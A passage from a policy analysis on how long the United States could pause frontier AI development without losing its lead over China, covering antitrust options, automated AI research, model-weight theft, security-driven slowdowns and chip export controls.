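The government could remove most of this antitrust risk without forcing anyone to slow down. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge the agreement, though private parties could still sue. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies. It's less clear that an agreement to hold back a technology would qualify.

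A legal limit on all frontier developers would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. It would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Competitors may lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose arguments for safety are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules and spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Asking for regulation is also in the leading companies' commercial interest, since each would lose less from a pause that binds everyone than from pausing alone. That is a reason to examine their proposals in detail, particularly any rule that would be much more expensive for a newcomer to follow than for them.

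A mandate also has the weakness that a company can't restart until the government lets it, whereas a company that pauses voluntarily can restart the day it sees a rival catching up. If the limit applied only to American companies, officials would have to notice Chinese progress and act on it in time.

For now, the administration is asking the companies to slow down on their own if they are worried. One company can do that for a few weeks, as OpenAI did, but if several want to slow down together for longer, they will need the government's help.

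## How automated research and stolen models change the estimate

The central estimate is that the United States could pause for about nine months before China's developers, taken together, caught up. This assumes that research goes at a steady speed, that nobody steals a model, and that China's supply of chips keeps pace with America's. Any of these assumptions could fail in the next few years.

### When better AI speeds up research

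AI models already write code and run experiments for the people who build them. As the models improve, they can speed up this work, which produces better models sooner. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes it as a spectrum, with "full" self-improvement at the far end, where models build their successors without human help.

A simple example shows what the loop does to a lead. Suppose the leader's speed is 1 today and rises by a twelfth for every month of progress it makes, with progress measured in months at today's pace:

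speed = 1 + progress / 12

After t months, the leader has made 12 × (e^(t/12) − 1) months of progress. The last column of the table shows how much progress separates the leader from a follower that stays seven months behind.

| Months from now | Leader's speed | Progress made | Size of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 41.8 | 23.8 |

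The follower is always seven months behind, but after a year those months contain twice as much progress as they do today.

The loop also makes the loss from a pause look large. If the leader stops for three months now, in a year it will have made 13.4 months of progress, measured at today's pace, instead of 20.6, a loss of 7.2 months. But the leader will still be only three months behind its own schedule, and whether it loses its lead depends on how fast the follower moves in the meantime.

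If the leader instead pauses a year from now, the follower will have 14.4 months of progress to make up. If AI speeds up the follower's research as much as it did the leader's, the follower catches up in seven months. If AI helps half as much, so that the follower's speed is 1 + progress / 24, it needs 9.4 months. If AI doesn't help at all, it needs 14.4 months. Copying would shorten the second and third of these times.

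A follower whose model is nearly equal to the leader's probably gets less research help from it, because the follower has fewer chips. It can run fewer copies of the model as researchers and test fewer of their ideas. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of the two developers' computing power stays the same.

Adding AI researchers brings diminishing returns, though. In *why america wins*, the AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as productive as the best people in the field. Progress became only 25 times faster, because the researchers had to share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. If each tenfold increase in talent speeds up research by the same factor, that factor is about three. A follower with a sixteenth as many AI researchers would then work at a little over a quarter of the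 leader's speed, and more slowly still if it also had fewer chips for experiments.

Automated research therefore probably lets the United States pause for longer without losing its lead. The main exception is when a follower can use the leader's best public model for its own research. In the example, a follower working at the speed the leader had reached when it paused would catch up in 5.3 months. API access makes this easier because the model then runs on American chips, though the follower would still need its own chips for experiments.

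Automated research would also make being overtaken more dangerous. With steady progress, a leader that paused too long could retake the lead within a few years because it had more chips. But if the follower's better models sped up its research enough to outweigh the leader's chips, the follower's lead might keep growing. A leader that expects models to speed up research strongly should therefore restart earlier, even if the calculation allows a longer pause.

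The best sign that automated research was helping the leader more would be if China's lag, measured in months, grew while the ratio of the two countries' computing power and the amount of copying stayed the same. A steady lag would suggest that both countries were gaining equally from it.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share. The figure measures who does the work, not how fast the whole company moves. If AI does a quarter of the tasks but researchers still wait for chips to run their experiments, progress may hardly speed up.

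Anthropic has also said it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled, because more computing power and better methods devised by people could account for much of the increase.

Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a loop can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the added difficulty. The example above assumes that this always happens, but no one has observed it.

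Amodei is more worried. That same month, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and gave this as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. On 2 December, Rhodium Group still said full self-improvement was not yet possible, though perhaps near.

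The steady-progress estimate is therefore still reasonable for a pause in the next few months. It would need replacing if a developer's capabilities kept improving at least twice as fast as before without a matching increase in chips or staff.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more computing power leads to better methods and then to a durable lead. It suggests the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies. The Institute for Progress already puts the lead without distillation at 13 months, so the bottom of Anthropic's range doesn't require feedback from AI-assisted research. At the same conversion rate between computing power and lead time, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's computing power, unless that feedback widened the gap.

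### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A model's weights are stored in a file, and someone who steals it can run the model as soon as they have enough suitable chips, without collecting outputs or training anything. The theft can erase the whole lead in a day, including any part that came from keeping models private. In the steady-progress calculation, a six-month release delay eventually gives the United States a 13-month lead when internal models are included, but China would eliminate that lead if it stole the newest internal model.

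If the United States had already paused, China would take the lead as soon as it improved on the stolen model. If American companies were still working at full speed and prevented further thefts, they would slowly regain their lead. With a normal lead of seven months and an unaided Chinese speed of 0.6, they would be about three and a half months ahead after a year.

Stealing a model's training method saves a follower less time than stealing its weights, because the follower still has to train its own model. If that takes three months, as in Epoch AI's example, the leader keeps at least three months of its lead, and more if the follower lacks the chips for the run. But methods are harder to protect than weights, because employees know them and can pass them on when they talk to friends or change jobs.

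Theft doesn't remove the follower's shortage of chips either. ChinaTalk points out that running stolen models at scale takes computing power, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both weights and methods but stays three to six months behind through 2028. But China would still have the stolen model's abilities, which matters more than the length of the lead if the model is dangerous enough.

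The AI Futures Project judges that American AI companies are "currently far from having security that is robust to nation state actors". That assessment doesn't give the probability of a successful theft. The public may not learn of a theft for a long time, because the thief would have reason to keep it secret and the stolen model wouldn't affect test scores until the thief used or released it. A sudden jump in Chinese capability that chips and copying couldn't explain would be a warning sign, though an original discovery could also cause one.

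### Slowing down to improve security

The AI Futures Project argues that weak security can be a reason to slow down. If American companies race to build a far more capable model before they can protect it, China may soon steal it. Slowing down while working hard on security would delay that model but may preserve more of their lead.

Suppose the dangerous model is nine months of normal progress away and good security is 12 months away. At full speed, the United States builds the model three months before it can protect it. At three-quarters speed, both are ready in 12 months. By then, the lead has shrunk from seven months to 4.8 in the steady-progress calculation with an unaided Chinese speed of 0.6.

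Whether this is a good trade depends on the chance of theft. If p is the probability that China steals the model under racing, the average lead from racing is 7 × (1 − p). If the new security is perfect, slowing down gives a larger average lead when p is above 31%. If a 20% chance of theft remains after the slowdown, p has to be above 45%.

The argument fails if the companies can secure their models just as quickly without slowing down, for example by hiring more security staff and leaving researchers alone. But strict security also slows research, and the AI Futures Project warns in its older post that many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones. If the companies will lose some speed anyway, it makes sense to lose it before they have the model they most need to protect.

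Anthropic is now trying a small version of this. It has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and weight security, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) (in Greek). Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern that one had happened caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (in Spanish).

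Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, but three quarters of the eight weeks that usually separate the leading American company from its nearest rival. Anthropic probably loses less than six weeks, since it has delayed only pretraining and can keep improving its existing models.

La Nación also reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Without knowing how serious they were or how many remain, outsiders can't tell how much harder its weights have become to steal. Better evidence would be a realistic independent test in which a team with a state's resources tried to steal the weights and failed. The United States could then plan for a longer pause, because it could rely on more of the measured lead.

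### China's supply of chips

The Commerce Department's November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies could considerably reduce China's computing power. The licence requirement starts at the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and foreign factories face tighter limits on making chips for Chinese designers.

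Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing the rented chips would add 1.3 months to the American lead, and losing both would add 2.8. These figures are uncertain, particularly for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Stricter enforcement also can't recover chips already in China.

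ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States and exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, which suggest videos or products. A broad reading of that exemption could let companies such as ByteDance keep much of their rented capacity. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops will delay the growth of its frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay in capability would be shorter.

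A court might also reject the rule. The Commerce Department used to say that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress hasn't passed the bill.

China's largest companies have some protection. They reportedly hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and more are said to be in Hong Kong. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written before the November rule, includes the view that Chinese developers have adapted to scarcity, which is now "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Tencent's president has since said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and will probably delay his company's models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

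China could eventually replace the lost chips with its own, but Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Memory is another obstacle. 80,000 Hours says only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and Hindustan Times reports that just a fifth of the fast memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable.

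DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, will help test how much controls on Nvidia chips slow China. The Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek has been training V5 on Huawei chips. If V5 trails the American frontier by the usual margin for DeepSeek's models, the controls will do less to slow China than the figures above suggest. A long delay or a weak model would suggest that the controls are slowing China, though the new limits on distillation could also be the cause.

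Rhodium Group has estimated how the American advantage in computing power might change by 2030. It compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including rented chips. This gives a smaller ratio than the 16-fold advantage used earlier. The last column converts Rhodium's figures into months, at 3.25 months per doubling, and does not account for copying.

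| Scenario | American advantage | Change in lead, compared with a sixfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12-fold | 3.25 months longer |
| Strict controls, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17-fold | 4.9 months longer |
| Strict controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5-fold | 0.9 months shorter |
| Looser controls, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5-fold | 0.9 months shorter |
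| Looser controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3-fold | 3.25 months shorter |

Copying would reduce these changes. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between strict and looser controls.

The first real evidence about enforcement should come after 17 February 2027, the licensing deadline for existing data centres. If the department refuses most applications and the data centres comply, a frontier developer could pause for longer without losing its lead. If it approves most of them, or the chips reach the same customers through intermediaries, the possible length of a pause changes little.

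Chip controls could also make theft more attractive, since a developer that can't train a frontier model has more reason to steal one. ChinaTalk raises this possibility and concludes that American companies need better security. Without it, a government that tightens chip controls to allow a slowdown could lose the extra months of lead in a single theft.

If Chinese chip production is strong, Rhodium expects the US chip advantage to be smaller in 2030 than in 2027, even under strict controls. Some members of the AI Futures Project favor slowing down aggressively once AI fully automates coding, which they don't expect until about 2030. If they are right, the United States may have less lead time for a slowdown when it most needs one.
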